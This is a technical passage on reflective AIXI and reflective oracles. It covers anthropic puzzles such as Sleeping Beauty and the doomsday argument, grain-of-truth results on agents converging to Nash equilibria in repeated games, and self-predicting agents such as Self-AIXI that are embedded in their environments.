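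The result in the table depends on the assumption that the tails hypothesis needs no address. If the shortest programs always include a one-bit room number, even when there is only one room, all three hypotheses take n + 2 bits, and the agent gives the self-indication answers of 1/3 and 1/2. A program that flips a coin to choose a room, but only when there are two, restores the self-sampling answers. Nobody has proved which kind of program is shortest.

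### Differences from self-sampling

Even with the coding in the table, reflective AIXI gives more weight to places with shorter addresses. It therefore doesn't exactly follow the self-sampling assumption, which gives every observer in the reference class the same probability. Suppose a world has a million rooms with identical copies, and most rooms take 20 bits to specify but the first takes only 5. The first room then gets about 3% of the weight, instead of the one millionth it would get under the self-sampling assumption.

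Some inequality is unavoidable if there are infinitely many copies, because equal positive weights would have an infinite sum. Inequality is harder to defend when there are only a few copies. Suppose there are two, and the address of room 1 is 2 bits shorter than that of room 2. Each copy is 80% confident that it is in room 1, only because of how the programming language encodes the rooms. Each will therefore pay 0.7 for a ticket worth 1 in room 1 and nothing in room 2. The copy in room 1 gains 0.3 and the other loses 0.7, so together they lose 0.4 every time.

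The limit on total log loss still applies to each copy separately, but it is higher for copies with longer addresses. A copy in one of the 20-bit rooms may incur up to 15 more bits of log loss than the copy in the first room before it learns where it is.

The reference class also differs from that of the self-sampling assumption, where someone has to decide whether to include, for example, all humans or all conscious beings. Reflective AIXI considers only places where the percepts match its entire history, which in practice often means only itself. Even the scratches on a rock might match if a sufficiently contrived function translates them into percepts, but describing that function makes the address very long.

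These differences affect the doomsday argument, which treats a person's early place in human history as evidence that relatively few people will ever live. Suppose you are the 60-billionth human. If your address counts births from the beginning, it takes about 36 bits however many people come later, so the argument fails. If it is your position in a list of everyone who will ever live, a future with 1,000 times as many people adds about 10 bits to the address and makes that future about 1,000 times less likely. Detailed evidence about extinction risks could still easily outweigh those 10 bits.

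### The serpent's advice

Bostrom's *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption* describes a case in which Adam and Eve are the first two humans and know that if Eve conceives, they will have billions of descendants who live in misery. A serpent tells them not to worry, because they had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being the first two people if billions will exist, but were certain to be if no one else ever does. The serpent concludes that even if the chance of conception would ordinarily be 1/2, it is now less than one in a billion.

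Bostrom agrees that this follows from the self-sampling assumption when the reference class includes all observers. In another version, Adam resolves to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past the cave. Adam can then be almost certain that a deer will appear, although the ordinary chance is one in 10,000. Bostrom thinks Adam would be rational to expect the deer but almost certainly wrong, and proposes a more general theory to avoid such results.

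Suppose that Eve is a reflective AIXI whose history rules out her being anyone else. Two hypotheses remain, that she is fertile and that she is not. Each consists of the world program, one bit for fertility and Eve's address. Her address is the same length however many descendants she has, so each hypothesis has probability 1/2. If sex is worth 1 to her and creating billions of miserable people is worth −10, sex has an expected value of 1 − 5 = −4, so she ignores the serpent. (These numbers can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.) By the same reasoning, Adam's probability for the deer stays at one in 10,000.

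However, this calculation treats addresses differently from the incubator calculation, where the black-bearded man's address was one bit longer if a second man existed. That extra bit is why seeing a black beard favored tails. If Eve's address grew in the same way, a billion descendants would add about 30 bits to it and the serpent would be right. Her address plausibly doesn't grow, since a program can find the first woman without information about how many people come after her. But a program can also find the man with the black beard whether or not there is another man. If his address has the same length in both worlds, seeing a black beard leaves heads and tails equally likely.

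### When Eve does not know who she is

The case changes if every descendant at some point has exactly the same history as Eve had before her decision. Suppose that an agent with this history gets 1 for having sex and loses 10 if it then learns either that it is a descendant or that it has just created billions of them. If it is a descendant, it can't avoid the loss, so sex is worth 1 more than abstaining. If it is Eve, sex is worth 4 less. With probability e of being Eve, the advantage of sex is

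(1 − e) − 4e = 1 − 5e,

so the agent has sex if e is below 1/5.

But e depends on what the agent's code chooses, because Eve runs the same code, and the descendants exist only if she had sex. Suppose Eve would have 2³² (about 4 billion) descendants, each with an address 28 bits longer than hers. If the code always chooses sex, the hypotheses that the agent is a descendant together have 2⁴ = 16 times the weight of the hypothesis that it is a fertile Eve. The infertile-Eve hypothesis has the same weight as the fertile one, so e = 2/18. If the code always abstains, a program that produces descendants has to override Eve's choice. If the override takes 10 more bits, the descendants' relative weight falls from 16 to 1/64.

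| What the code does | Probability of being Eve | Advantage of sex | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always has sex | 0.11 | 0.44 | Yes |
| Always abstains | 0.99 | −3.96 | Yes |

In the first row, the agent reasons that it is probably a descendant already, so it might as well have sex. In the second, it reasons that it is probably Eve and shouldn't take the risk. Choosing sex about half the time is also consistent, because e is then 1/5 and the two actions are equally good. As in the matching game, the choice of reflective oracle determines the outcome.

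With these numbers, both rows are consistent only if each descendant's address is 19 to 29 bits longer than Eve's. If the difference is smaller, only having sex is consistent, and if it is larger, only abstaining is.

The 10-bit override is also questionable. A program's prior weight depends on its length, but the agent's choice changes the program's output, not its length. Consider a program that runs Eve's code and then reads a descendant's percepts. If Eve abstains, the program finds no descendant and may search forever. The oracle then completes the program's output arbitrarily, and the resulting percepts may match the agent's history. If they do, the program keeps its weight without any override, and the rewards it predicts depend on the oracle.

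### Memory loss

Reflective AIXI always acts on its full history, so the formalism cannot directly represent forgetting, but an environment can imitate it. To replace the agent's history with a different one, the environment starts a new copy with the new history, lets it act in the original agent's place, and gives the original whatever reward the copy receives. Without the environment passing on these rewards, the original would care no more about its future after the memory loss than about a stranger's, because it values only rewards in its own percepts.

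An oracle machine can run an environment that tampers with the agent's memories, so the agent can consider the hypothesis that its memories are false. But if the false memories describe a simple world, the agent will at first act as though it lived there, because a hypothesis that describes only that world is shorter than one that also describes the tampering.

The Sleeping Beauty problem involves memory loss of this kind. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and an experimenter tosses a fair coin. The experimenter wakes her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, erases her memory of that day and wakes her again on Tuesday. When Beauty wakes, what probability should she give to heads? "Halfers" answer 1/2, "thirders" answer 1/3, and the dispute continues. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues that principles some halfers accept lead to an answer below 1/2.

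If Beauty is a reflective AIXI and the addresses work as in the incubator table, she assigns probability 1/2 to heads and 1/4 to each of the two wakings after tails, which makes her a halfer. *Beauty and the Bets* (Hitchcock, 2004) defends 1/3 with a Dutch book argument, in which someone with the wrong probabilities accepts a series of bets that guarantees a loss. A halfer who reasons causally will accept the following bets, which together guarantee a loss.

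| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on Sunday | −14.8 | +15.1 |
| Bet at each waking | +10.1 | −9.9, twice |
| Total | −4.7 | −4.7 |

When she wakes, Beauty values the second bet at (10.1 − 9.9)/2 = 0.1. She treats her choice at any other waking as fixed, so she accepts the bet each time. Her decision has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma against a copy.

On Sunday, she can foresee this. If refusing the Sunday bet also cancels the later ones, she refuses and loses nothing. If the later bets are coming anyway, they are worth −4.85 to her on average. The Sunday bet adds 0.15, so she accepts it and is certain to lose 4.7.

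A halfer who reasons evidentially would decline the second bet, because she would treat her choice as evidence of what she does at the other waking and so value accepting at (10.1 − 19.8)/2 = −4.85. But *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2017) gives a variant of the problem in which evidential reasoners accept a guaranteed loss whether they are halfers or thirders.

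### How likely is Tuesday?

Reflective AIXI may not assign probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A rival estimate is 0.49 for Monday after heads, 0.49 for Monday after tails and 0.02 for Tuesday. The reasoning is that the shortest program probably simulates physics and then follows one continuous stream of sense data. Such a program works equally well for Monday after either result, but it needs extra instructions for Tuesday to skip the forgotten day.

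The program might instead search the simulated world for a record of the agent's memories and read off what comes next. Since the memories are the same on both days, Tuesday would be as easy to find as Monday. If only tails requires an extra bit to choose between the days, the probabilities are again 1/2 for heads and 1/4 for each day after tails.

If Monday's address has the same length after heads and tails, and Tuesday's is k bits longer, the probability of heads is

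1/(2 + 2⁻ᵏ).

This gives 1/3 for k = 0, 0.4 for k = 1 and 0.49 for k = 4.6. So a difference of fewer than five bits moves the answer from the thirder's to nearly the halfer's.

The rival estimate of 0.49 would not protect the agent from a sure loss. The agent would decline the waking bet in the table, but it would accept if the payment for heads rose from 10.1 to 10.6. It would then lose 4.2 after heads and 4.7 after tails. For any probability of heads above 1/3, payments can be chosen that guarantee a causal reasoner a loss. At exactly 1/3, bets of this form no longer guarantee one.

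### How much depends on the programming language

Most of these cases depend on a difference of a few bits in description length, and changing the programming language can easily shift description lengths by that much. For example, Tuesday may take as many bits to specify as Monday in one language and ten more in another. The calculations also assume that the shortest program describes the world and the address separately, but a program that uses some of the same bits for both might be shorter.

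Experience can correct the weights if the agent remembers enough of it. Suppose the two-room experiment is repeated forever, and each copy sees its room number after every round. Kusum's calibration theorem holds on every sequence, so it holds for every copy. A copy that keeps giving room 1 a probability of 80% but finds itself there only half the time will eventually change its forecasts. Sleeping Beauty can't learn this way if the experimenter also erases the record of each waking, because the evidence never becomes part of her history.

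## Several reflective agents learning about each other

An agent that knows it faces a copy of itself has nothing to learn about the other player's reasoning, because the copy runs the same code. Agents with different priors have to learn about each other from experience. Each agent's actions then depend on what it has learned about the others, which are learning about it at the same time.

### The grain of truth problem

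Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own rewards, has a prior over the others' policies, and acts to maximize its expected discounted reward. In a working paper with the same title, Kalai and Lehrer (1990) state that if each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth about its opponent's policy, the players eventually predict the future of the game accurately and play a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

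The condition is hard to meet because the players' policies depend on their priors. A player with a prior over some class of policies plays a best response to it, and the other players must give this best response positive weight. The class therefore has to contain best responses to priors over the class. Finding a large class with this property is the grain of truth problem, which Hutter listed as an open problem in 2009.

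Wyeth and colleagues point out two unhelpful answers. A class containing only the policies of one Nash equilibrium has the property but leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all policies contains every best response but is uncountable, so no prior can give each member positive weight.

### Why tit-for-tat breaks a small class

Kalai and Lehrer's own example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Leike gives it the following rewards for the row player.

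| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3/4 | 0 |
| Player defects | 1 | 1/4 |

Suppose the players consider only trigger policies. A trigger policy cooperates until some planned step or until the opponent defects, then defects forever. One trigger policy has no planned step and defects only in retaliation.

Once a player has defected, its opponent will defect forever, so the best response is to keep defecting. The player therefore only has to decide when to defect first. With γₜ = 2⁻ᵗ, mutual cooperation forever is worth 0.75, and defecting now is worth 0.625. Suppose the player is sure that the opponent will cooperate at this step. It believes with probability p that the opponent plans to defect from the next step on, and otherwise expects the opponent never to defect first. Cooperating until the opponent defects is then worth 0.75 − 0.3125p. This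 is less than 0.625 if p is above 0.4, so the player then does best to defect now, one step before the opponent might.

The best response to any prior is itself a trigger policy, so the opponent's prior gives it positive weight. Two players who best respond either both cooperate forever or both defect forever from some step on. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria.

Leike and colleagues note that adding tit-for-tat to the class breaks this property. Tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then repeats the opponent's last action. A policy has to cover every history, including one in which the player has just defected for the first time. Suppose the player then gives probability 0.8 to the opponent playing tit-for-tat and 0.2 to permanent retaliation. The opponent will defect at the next step in either case, but tit-for-tat would cooperate again after the player did.

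Defecting forever is worth 0.25. Cooperating for two steps, then continuing to cooperate only if the opponent cooperated at the second step, is worth 0.3125, the best the player can do. But this plan is neither tit-for-tat nor a trigger policy, so it is outside the enlarged class. Even if the plan were added, players who considered it might have other best responses that are still outside the class.

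### How the reflective class solves it

The reflective class contains the best responses. For a fixed oracle O, the players consider every policy that an oracle machine using O can run. The game and the other players' policies form what Wyeth and colleagues call a player's subjective environment. If oracle machines can run the game and the policies, this environment is in the reflective class, so an oracle machine can also run an optimal policy for it. The reflective mixture construction also works for policies, giving a mixture ζ that belongs to the policy class and dominates it.

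If a player uses ζ as its model of each opponent, the environment it expects is in the class, and so is its best response. The other players' ζ dominates this best response, so they have a grain of truth about it. The class also contains every computable policy, including tit-for-tat, the trigger policies and the forgiving plan above. Wyeth and colleagues count 22 years between Kalai and Lehrer's paper and the discovery of the first non-trivial class of this kind.

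What follows for the players depends on what they know at the start and how they act.

| What the players know | How they act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The game and each other's policies | Optimally | A subgame-perfect equilibrium from the first step |
| The game, which repeats, but not each other's policies | Bayes-optimally | Play comes close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium |
| Neither | Bayes-optimally | Play may never come close to an equilibrium |
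| Neither | By Thompson sampling | The probability that each policy is an ε-best response tends to 1 |

### Players who know each other's policies

When every player acts optimally given the others' policies, each policy depends on all the others. Leike and colleagues proved that such policies still exist and that oracle machines can run them. A fixed procedure takes the source code of the game and all the players and outputs an optimal policy for one player. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there are programs that each apply this procedure to the code of all the players, including their own. Each program halts because it only queries the oracle O about the others, and each is exactly optimal against the rest.

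The policies form a subgame perfect Nash equilibrium, which means they remain best responses after every history, even one that never occurs. If the game is computable and O is limit computable, the policies are also limit computable.

Leike explains that in matching pennies, both players must choose heads with probability 1/2 in every round. If one favored a side, the other would have a deterministic best response, and favoring that side would no longer be optimal. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has several equilibria, so the choice of O can determine which one the players reach.

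This theorem does not show how players would learn each other's policies. Without that knowledge, a Bayesian player may not play an equilibrium. In an example from Wyeth and colleagues, a Bayesian playing rock, paper, scissors might choose paper instead of randomizing evenly because the opponent has usually chosen rock.

### Bayesian players who know the game

Now suppose the players repeat a game with computable rewards without knowing each other's policies. Each player sees everyone's actions and knows its own rewards. It does not need to know the others' rewards, because it does not assume they play well. Each player models every opponent with ζ and acts optimally given that model.

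An ε-Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player could gain more than ε by changing only its own. Wyeth and colleagues prove that, for every ε > 0, with probability 1 there is a time after which future histories have nearly the same probabilities as they would if the players followed some ε-Nash equilibrium. They show that players using ζ meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, then apply Kalai and Lehrer's theorem.

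In matching pennies, the players must therefore end up randomizing, although a Bayesian always has a deterministic best response. Suppose that only the current reward counts and that player 1 wins if the coins match. Each player's forecasts converge to the other's actual probabilities, so the error eventually stays below 1/2. If player 1 then forecasts heads with probability above 1/2, it is certain to play heads. Player 2 must therefore also forecast heads with probability above 1/2, so it is certain to play tails. But then player 1's forecast of heads must be below 1/2, a contradiction. A forecast below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction, so player 1's forecast must be exactly 1/2, and the same argument applies to player 2.

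The oracle makes these exact ties possible. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 play heads at some early step. Suppose player 1 gives weight 0.1 to player 2's actual policy, and its other hypotheses contribute 0.46 to the probability of heads. Player 2 gives weight 0.2 to player 1's actual policy, and its other hypotheses contribute 0.38. Their forecasts of heads are then

player 1: 0.46 + 0.1q₂,
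player 2: 0.38 + 0.2q₁.

If q₂ were 1, player 1 would forecast 0.56 and play heads. Player 2 would then forecast 0.58 and play tails, so q₂ would be 0. If q₂ were 0, player 1 would forecast 0.46 and play tails, and player 2 would forecast 0.38 and play heads, so q₂ would be 1. The only consistent values are q₁ = 0.6 and q₂ = 0.4, which put both forecasts at exactly 1/2. Each player is then indifferent between heads and tails, and randomizes only because O answers the players' tie-breaking queries with the probabilities that keep both indifferent. As the forecasts become more accurate, q₁ and q₂ also approach 1/2.

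The theorem describes how the players behave, not how good their policies are. Suppose two players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperate forever because each believes that the other would retaliate forever after a defection. They behave exactly like two trigger policies in equilibrium. But if player 2 would overlook a single defection, player 1 would get 0.875 from defecting once, not the 0.625 it expects from doing so. Player 1's policy is then not a best response to player 2's, and player 1 never finds out because it never defects.

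Leike and colleagues wrote in 2016 that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem immediately implies that every Bayesian player's policy is an ε-best response from some time on. The example shows that this claim is stronger than the theorem. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the 2016 paper, note that the earlier paper neither constructed the required class of policies nor gave a proof. They also correct its claim that all players must know the others are Bayesian. A player only needs to give the others' actual policies positive weight, and ζ does so for every policy in the class, Bayesian or not.

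### Bayesian players who do not know the game

Players who do not know the game may never approach an equilibrium, even though each has a grain of truth. This happens in the earlier example from Leike and colleagues, where two players with dogmatic priors play matching pennies. Player 1 keeps repeating heads, heads, tails and player 2 always plays heads, so their average rewards are 2/3 and 1/3. With γₜ = 2⁻ᵗ, the players' values before each round are as follows.

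| Round of the cycle | Player 1 | Player 2 | Winner | Value for player 1 | Value for player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | Player 1 | 6/7 | 1/7 |
| 2 | Heads | Heads | Player 1 | 5/7 | 2/7 |
| 3 | Tails | Heads | Player 2 | 3/7 | 4/7 |

By on-policy convergence, both players learn the values in the table, which never fall below 1/7. If each gives a weight of 0.99 to the threat of reward 0 forever, it values any deviation at no more than 0.01, so it carries on. (The weight may have to be higher to cover the early rounds, when the estimates are still inaccurate.)

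Either player could achieve a value of 1 by switching to a policy that wins every round, so at least one of them is always 4/7 or more below what it could achieve. They therefore never reach an ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε below 4/7.

Leike points out that the threatening environments are not matching pennies games. A player who knew the game could not believe the threat, because flipping a fair coin wins half the rounds on average against any opponent. Player 2 expects only 1/7 from its policy at the start of each cycle, so if it knew the game, it would switch to flipping a coin.

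### Players who keep exploring

The main convergence theorem of Leike and colleagues replaces Bayes-optimal policies with ones that are asymptotically optimal in mean, such as Thompson sampling. The game can be any rule, computable with O, that gives the probabilities of all the players' percepts from the history and their current actions, so it need not consist of repeated rounds. The players need not know the rule, how many opponents they have, or even that they have any.

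According to the theorem, for every ε > 0, the probability that any given player's policy is an ε-best response tends to 1. Each player's subjective environment is in the reflective class because oracle machines can run the game and all the policies. Asymptotic optimality then implies that the expected gap between the player's value and the best achievable value tends to 0. The gap is never negative, so if its expected value is 0.001, for example, the probability of a gap of 0.1 or more is at most 1%. If this holds for both players in a two-player game, their policies form a 0.1-Nash equilibrium with probability at least 98%.

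The theorem covers Thompson samplers whose priors are estimable and sum to 1, since oracle machines can run them. If the oracle O is limit computable, so are these policies. One set of limit-computable policies therefore converges in this sense in every computable game. Leike adds that the players may use different discount functions and draw new hypotheses at different times.

Two Thompson samplers playing matching pennies end up randomizing almost evenly most of the time. Either can secure an average of 1/2 by flipping a coin, so an ε-best response is worth at least 1/2 − ε. The values sum to 1, so neither player can get more than 1/2 + ε. If one player became too predictable, the other could exploit this to get more than 1/2 + ε.

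This form of equilibrium is weaker than subgame perfection. The players generally don't learn what would happen after histories that never occur, so their policies may respond badly to those histories. Leike and colleagues consider this unavoidable when the environment is unknown.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Leike notes that two Thompson samplers may not learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because always defecting is also an equilibrium. Whether they cooperate depends on their priors and on chance. Exploration can also prevent cooperation. If the opponent responds to any defection by defecting forever, a single exploratory defection reduces the player's reward from 3/4 per step to at most 1/4 from then on. Defecting is then the best response, so the player still meets the theorem's standard.

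### Nachbar's theorem and deterministic policies

Before reflective oracles, several results suggested that no large class could solve the problem. The economist John Nachbar proved in papers from 1997 and 2005 that, in repeated games such as matching pennies, no class of policies meets all of the following conditions, as Leike summarizes them:

- Learnability: each player learns to predict the others' actions.
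- Caution and symmetry: the class still contains a policy after simple changes, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- Purity: for some fixed ε > 0, every stochastic policy in the class has a deterministic counterpart in the class that takes only actions to which the stochastic policy gives a probability above ε.
- Consistency: each player always has an ε-best response in the class.

Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) illustrates the difficulty with two players who each believe the other is flipping a coin of fixed but unknown bias. Suppose player 2 has played heads in six of ten rounds. If player 1 started with a uniform prior over the bias, it forecasts heads with probability 7/12, so it is certain to play heads, while player 2 still expects a coin flip. In later rounds, player 1 sometimes plays heads with certainty and sometimes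 tails with certainty. No coin of fixed bias would do this, so player 2's prior gives player 1's actual policy no weight.

Matching pennies also shows roughly why Nachbar's conditions conflict. Suppose player 1 has a good response to its beliefs. Purity requires the class to contain a deterministic version of this response. Caution and symmetry require it to also contain a policy for player 2 that plays the opposite side every time. If player 2 uses that policy, player 1 loses every round. But learnability requires that player 1 learn to predict player 2, so player 1 could win every round, which contradicts the assumption that its response was good.

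The reflective class meets every condition except purity. Wyeth and colleagues show that purity fails by constructing a policy similar to the environment used earlier to rule out deterministic optimal policies. At step t, the policy asks O whether the tth oracle machine would play heads with probability above 1/2, then plays tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. Every deterministic policy in the class therefore takes an action at some step that this policy never takes at that step, so none can be its counterpart.

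This also blocks the argument from matching pennies. An opponent can query O about a player's policy, but if the player is indifferent and O's answers make it randomize, the opponent learns only the probability of each side and can't reliably play the opposite one.

### Random rewards

Foster and Young's own theorem holds for any prior, any way of learning from observed actions and any degree of patience. It covers two-player zero-sum games, such as matching pennies, in which both players give every action positive probability in every equilibrium. Before play begins, each reward changes by a small random amount drawn from a continuous distribution, and only the player who receives that reward knows the amount. For almost all draws, with probability one, some player never learns to predict the other and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium.

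Suppose again that only the current reward counts. As shown above, accurate forecasts in matching pennies require both players to be indifferent between heads and tails. If winning with heads is worth 1.01 to player 2 and winning with tails is worth 1, player 2 is indifferent only when it forecasts that player 1 will play heads with probability exactly 101/201. If a random bonus replaces the 0.01, the required forecast is a random real number. The actual forecast can't depend on the bonus, because it is about player 1, who doesn't know the bonus. After ten rounds there are about a million possible histories, so the forecast has at most that many possible values. The probability that one of them exactly equals the required number is 0, and the same holds after any number of rounds.

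Patient players might be predictable in some rounds without randomizing. Foster and Young therefore show that if forecasts were accurate, both players would have to randomize for many rounds in a row, which again requires an equality that has probability 0.

An outside observer may not notice that players have failed to learn to predict each other. Foster and Young mention fictitious play, in which each player responds to the observed frequencies of the other's past actions. In matching pennies, these frequencies approach those of the equilibrium in the long run, although the players do not learn to predict each other's next action.

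Wyeth and colleagues reply that rewards cannot change by arbitrary real numbers in the reflective setting. Oracle machines must be able to run the players' policies. There are only countably many such machines and countably many histories, so there are only countably many forecasts. These can include the exact forecasts that all the players in the class require, even though they leave out almost every real number. Wyeth and colleagues add that O influences the mixture through its completions of machines that may not halt, which is enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. In the example with q₁ and q₂, O did this through its answers to the players' tie-breaking queries.

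The theorems therefore apply to different rewards. The reflective result covers every computable reward function, but a random draw from a continuous distribution almost never produces one. Every uncomputable bonus has a reflective oracle that encodes it, but choosing that oracle after the draw could make the forecasts depend on private information, which Foster and Young exclude.

### One oracle for everyone

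All the positive results assume that the players share one reflective oracle. A player may never learn to predict an opponent whose policy depends on a different oracle, just as predictors with different oracles may disagree forever.

The players would have to settle on the same reflective oracle, for example by running exactly the same search for one. Agreeing on the definition would not be enough, because many oracles meet it.

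A shared oracle also partly replaces classical game theory's assumption that the players are in equilibrium. When the players know each other's policies, O's answers determine which equilibrium they play, and nothing explains how the players came to coordinate on O. The learning theorems assume less, because the players can have different priors and do not have to expect any particular equilibrium. But the theorems still require O to answer every player's queries consistently, including at ties.

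Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and find it hard to justify for human players. In its favor, they argue that people should model others as having roughly the same computing power as themselves. Since that power is limited, people's reasoning about each other's reasoning has to stop somewhere, and a reflective oracle is one possible model of how it stops. They find the idea "at least distantly plausible" because some of these oracles are limit computable. More speculatively, they suggest that members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind might share an oracle.

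The assumption is easier to defend for a single agent that predicts its own behavior, because the agent can use the same oracle to model itself and its environment. The actual environment doesn't have to use an oracle, as long as it belongs to the agent's class.

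## Removing the boundary between agent and environment

Reflective AIXI can model worlds that contain copies of it, but it still treats itself as outside the world. Its hypotheses take its actions as inputs and don't explain them. When it plans, it takes the maximum over all its future actions, so it assumes that it will control every one of them whatever happens in the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares such an agent to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons. But the world can damage an agent's hardware in a way that a game can't damage the player's brain.

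### A robot in a radioactive room

Wyeth illustrates the problem with an example suggested by Samuel Alexander, in which a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms may flip bits in the robot's circuits and make it misbehave.

Suppose the robot first chooses a room and then whether to collect waste there or drop it. Collecting gives a reward of 1 in the hot room and 0.6 in the safe room, and dropping gives 0. In the hot room, radiation makes the robot drop the waste half the time, whatever it chose. The history records the actions the robot actually carries out.

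The hot room is therefore worth at most 0.5 per visit on average, less than the safe room. But reflective AIXI plans to collect the waste, and collecting in the hot room has always given 1, so it values the hot room at 1 and keeps going back. Each failure looks like a decision to drop the waste in the history, and reflective AIXI assumes it can decide differently next time. Its mixture contains no hypotheses about its own actions, so it never learns to expect the failures.

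Wyeth and Hutter's earlier solution, which Wyeth calls hardened AIXI, recalculates what the agent would have chosen after each past history and uses those choices in place of the recorded actions. The radiation then looks like an ordinary part of the environment, in which choosing to collect waste in the hot room succeeds only half the time. The alternative is an agent that predicts its own actions. If it expects to drop the waste half the time in the hot room, it values that room at 0.5 and chooses the safe one.

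The two solutions differ if the radiation always swaps the two actions. Hardened AIXI learns to choose "drop" in the hot room, so the robot collects the waste and earns 1. The self-predicting agent keeps choosing "collect" there, learns that it always ends up dropping the waste, and moves to the safe room for 0.6. Wyeth finds this acceptable, on the view that a decision theory is meant to identify which action the agent wants to take if it has control.

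### One mixture for actions and percepts

The most direct way to build a self-predicting agent is to apply Solomonoff induction to the whole history, including the agent's actions. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. It plans like AIXI, using the probability of each percept given the history and the current action. But each of its hypotheses generates both actions and percepts, so joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about the world, like the evidential agents described earlier.

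Without a reflective oracle, this can fail even in a trivial environment. Suppose each action is 0 or 1 and the reward always equals the action. Then every even-numbered bit of the history repeats the bit before it, and the ordinary universal predictor can fail to learn this rule. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that for some sequences of actions, the probability the joint mixture assigns to all the rewards so far tends to 0. AIXI's mixture takes the actions as given, so the corresponding probability never falls below some fixed positive number.

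In deterministic environments, rescaling the joint mixture's forecasts to sum to 1 makes the probability of the correct percept converge to 1, whatever the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter leave the stochastic case open. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful action sequences. They consider the worst case because joint AIXI's actions come from outside its hypothesis class, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about them.

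A reflective oracle solves this problem. Let ξ now be a reflective mixture over whole histories, and let ν be any environment in the reflective class. Consider the hypothesis that actions follow ξ's own forecasts while percepts follow ν. An oracle machine can sample from this hypothesis, so ξ gives it some positive weight w. By dominance, for every history made up of actions a and percepts e,

ξ(actions) · ξ(percepts) ≥ w · ξ(actions) · ν(e | a),

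where ξ(actions) is the product of the probabilities that ξ gives to the individual actions, and ξ(percepts) is the corresponding product for percepts. The action probabilities cancel, so ξ's percept forecasts dominate every environment in the class for every sequence of actions. The argument doesn't work for joint AIXI because nothing ensures that its class contains hypotheses that copy the mixture's own forecasts.

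### Agents that predict their own policy

Joint AIXI predicts its next action but still assumes that it will control all later ones, so it would also return to the hot room. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, chooses only its current action. It predicts percepts with a mixture ψ of environments and its own actions with a separate mixture ζ of policies. It takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward, assuming that percepts follow ψ and all later actions follow ζ.

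At first, Self-AIXI improves on its predicted behavior by only a single action. But ζ can learn that the agent makes such an improvement at every step. The predicted future then includes those improvements, and the agent's next choice improves on them in turn. Catt and colleagues proved that under certain conditions, Self-AIXI's behavior converges to AIXI's.

One condition is that ζ must give positive weight to Self-AIXI's own policy, which itself depends on ζ. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* and Wyeth both point out that the 2023 paper assumes a suitable class of policies without constructing one. The reflective policy class meets the condition:

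1. Let ζ be the reflective mixture of all policies that oracle machines can run, which the players in the previous section used to model their opponents.
2. An oracle machine can estimate the value of each current action to any precision, because this only requires averaging over the percepts and actions that ψ and ζ predict.
3. The tie-breaking query then selects an action with the highest value.

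These steps describe an oracle machine that runs Self-AIXI. Self-AIXI's policy is therefore in the class, so ζ dominates it, and ζ's forecasts converge to the agent's choices with probability 1.

Self-reflective AIXI, which Wyeth proposed in July 2025, also chooses only its current action, but it predicts actions and percepts with the single mixture ξ.

| Agent | Mixtures | Actions it assumes it controls | What its actions are evidence about |
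|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective AIXI | Percepts only | All | Nothing |
| Joint AIXI | One for actions and percepts | All | The world, including itself |
| Self-AIXI | Separate ones for actions and percepts | The current one | Its own policy |
| Self-reflective AIXI | One for actions and percepts | The current one | The world, including itself |

If an oracle machine can reproduce the radiation's effects, self-reflective AIXI learns to predict how often it will malfunction. If the radiation also gives every action a fixed minimum chance of occurring, the agent's estimate of each action's value converges to the true value, given how the agent will actually behave afterwards.

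### How much the choice of mixture matters

A joint mixture can represent a connection between the agent and its world that separate mixtures seem to miss. Suppose the agent's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, and the world consists of a copy of the agent and 50 bits of rules. A single program can use the same 1,000 bits for both the agent and its copy, so the joint mixture's total log loss is at most about 1,050 bits. With separate mixtures, the limits on log loss are about 1,000 bits for the policy and 1,050 for the environment, or 2,050 in total. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives this kind of comparison as a reason to prefer the joint mixture, but cautions that the limits may be loose.

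With a reflective oracle, the second limit is indeed loose. Wyeth shows that the joint mixture and the product of the separate mixtures each dominate the other. An oracle machine can take its actions from ζ and its percepts from ψ, so this combination is one of the joint mixture's hypotheses. Conversely, the joint mixture's percept forecasts are an environment in the reflective class, and its action forecasts are a policy in that class. So ψ gives positive weight to one and ζ to the other. Multiplying the two dominance inequalities gives

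ψ(percepts) · ζ(actions) ≥ w₁ · w₂ · ξ(history),

where w₁ and w₂ are these weights. If each weight is 2⁻²⁰, the separate mixtures' total loss exceeds the joint mixture's by at most 40 bits on every history. In the example, it is at most about 1,090 bits, not 2,050, and the difference stays at 40 bits however complicated the agent is.

Self-AIXI can therefore learn that it is part of its world, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't. Wyeth describes the remaining difference as essentially one of inductive bias. This difference has little effect on predictions in the long run, but it can matter much more for decisions, because a constant factor in the weights may determine which action the agent takes and therefore what evidence it gets.

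### Sink or swim

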